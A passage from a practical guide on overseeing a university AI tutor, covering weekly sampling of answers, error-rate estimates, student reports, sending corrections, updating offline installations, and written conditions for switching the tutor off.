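The review will usually miss a fault that affects only one student, but it is better at finding faults that recur. If the tutor gives eight students the same false explanation, there is a 90% chance that the sample includes at least one of those eight answers.

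A single week also gives only a rough estimate of the overall error rate. If one answer in 50 is false, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 11%. After ten weeks, 10 false answers in 500 would narrow the range to 1–3.6%.

### The weekly review

Reading 50 answers takes about an hour if the reviewer knows the course. The reviewer should see the question, the retrieved passages and the model version, but not the student's name (see "Protecting student data and meeting legal duties"). For each false answer, the reviewer records whether the search, the notes or the model caused it, because each cause needs a different fix.

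Another 20 answers a week should come from where errors are most likely, such as questions for which the search found no close match. If a tenth of those are false, the reviewer will find two more errors a week. These must be counted separately, because including them would overstate the tutor's error rate. The reviewer should also read five whole conversations a week, since single answers don't show whether the tutor skipped the lecturer's steps or gave in to a persistent student.

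Students who use the report button should only have to say what seems wrong. Many reports will be mistaken. If students flagged answers at the same rates as the engineering students did, then out of all 2,000 answers they would flag about 37 of the 40 false ones and 413 of the 1,960 correct ones. Mistaken reports are still useful because they often reveal a confusing explanation. Students should get a reply within a few days, or they will stop reporting.

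### Sending corrections

Suppose the review finds that the tutor told a student a p-value of 0.03 means a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true. The reviewer should first check how often the tutor makes this mistake by asking it the same question in 20 different ways. If it gives the false explanation six times, other students have probably read it too.

The correction should name the mistake, because students can't work out what to unlearn from "we have improved the tutor." It could say, "In the past two weeks, the tutor told some of you that the p-value is the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true." If the program stores answers under coded accounts, it can show this message at the next login to everyone who received the false explanation, without revealing their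 names to staff. If it keeps only a random sample of answers, the lecturer should send the correction to the whole course. When the mistake affects graded work, the markers need to know as well.

Staff then fix the cause, delete any stored copy of the answer and add the question to the test set. A fix can make another problem worse. Liu, Xiao and colleagues added instructions to ten chatbots to prevent common failures, and tested them with 200 college students playing the intended users. The share of conversations with incorrect content fell from 10.3% to 2.1%, but the share in which the chatbot gave the answer too early rose from 6.0% to 9.8%. The lecturer should therefore repeat the conversations in which a student pushes for the solution after any change to the instructions.

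### Updating offline devices

In the Ugandan system, staff update the tutor by replacing model files in a folder, without changing the program. This is simple, but because the computers are offline, someone has to visit each one or hand out USB sticks to deliver a correction, and a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 4 GB.

Most corrections don't need a new model. If the program keeps course notes and instructions in separate files, a correction may be only a few kilobytes, which students can receive by phone or copy from a classmate. The first screen should show the version number and date of both the model and the notes. The lecturer can announce in class which version is current and read the corrections aloud for anyone who hasn't updated.

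A new instruction that works with Mistral 7B may fail with TinyLlama, so staff should test each update on every model students have. They should also ask for volunteers to share some conversations, because without a central log they have no other sample to review.

Nobody can switch off an offline tutor remotely. A built-in expiry date can make the program stop working at the end of the term unless the student installs an update. This is unreliable on old computers with dead clock batteries, which often show the wrong date, so the lecturer still has to tell students to stop using a faulty version.

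### When to switch the tutor off

The university should write down the conditions before the course starts and name one person who can act on them without asking a committee. The table lists suggested conditions for an ordinary course.

| What staff find | What they do |
|---|---|
| Outsiders can reach the server or its logs | Switch off at once |
| A student mentions self-harm and gets no support text, or gets a wrong phone number | Switch off until the fixed text works |
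| The search or the content filter has stopped working | Switch off until it works again |
| The tutor gives away the solution to a current graded exercise | Block that exercise the same day, and switch off if it happens again |
| At least 4 of the week's 50 random answers are false | Read 100 more, and switch off if at least 6 of those are false |
| Nobody can review answers or alerts | Close the tutor until someone can |

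The limit of 4 in 50 gives few false alarms. A tutor with a 2% error rate reaches it in about 2% of weeks, one with a 5% rate in 24%, and one with a 10% rate in 75%. With the second check, staff are very unlikely to close a good tutor because of one unlucky week. But a tutor that is wrong 5% of the time could pass for months, so staff should also add up the results for each four-week period and do the same second check if at least 10 of the 200 answers are false.

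A fall in participation needs a slower response. If students submit fewer exercises or stop coming to tutorials after the tutor opens, the lecturer should ask them why and compare the figures with earlier years. It may be enough to limit the tutor to hints or close it until students have attempted the week's exercise.

Staff can switch off a tutor hosted on a campus server simply by replacing the chat page with a notice. The notice should list office hours, the relevant pages of the notes and the student support contacts, because some students will see it the night before an exam. Staff should test this procedure once before the course begins. Before reopening the tutor, they should repair the fault and repeat the release tests with new cases.
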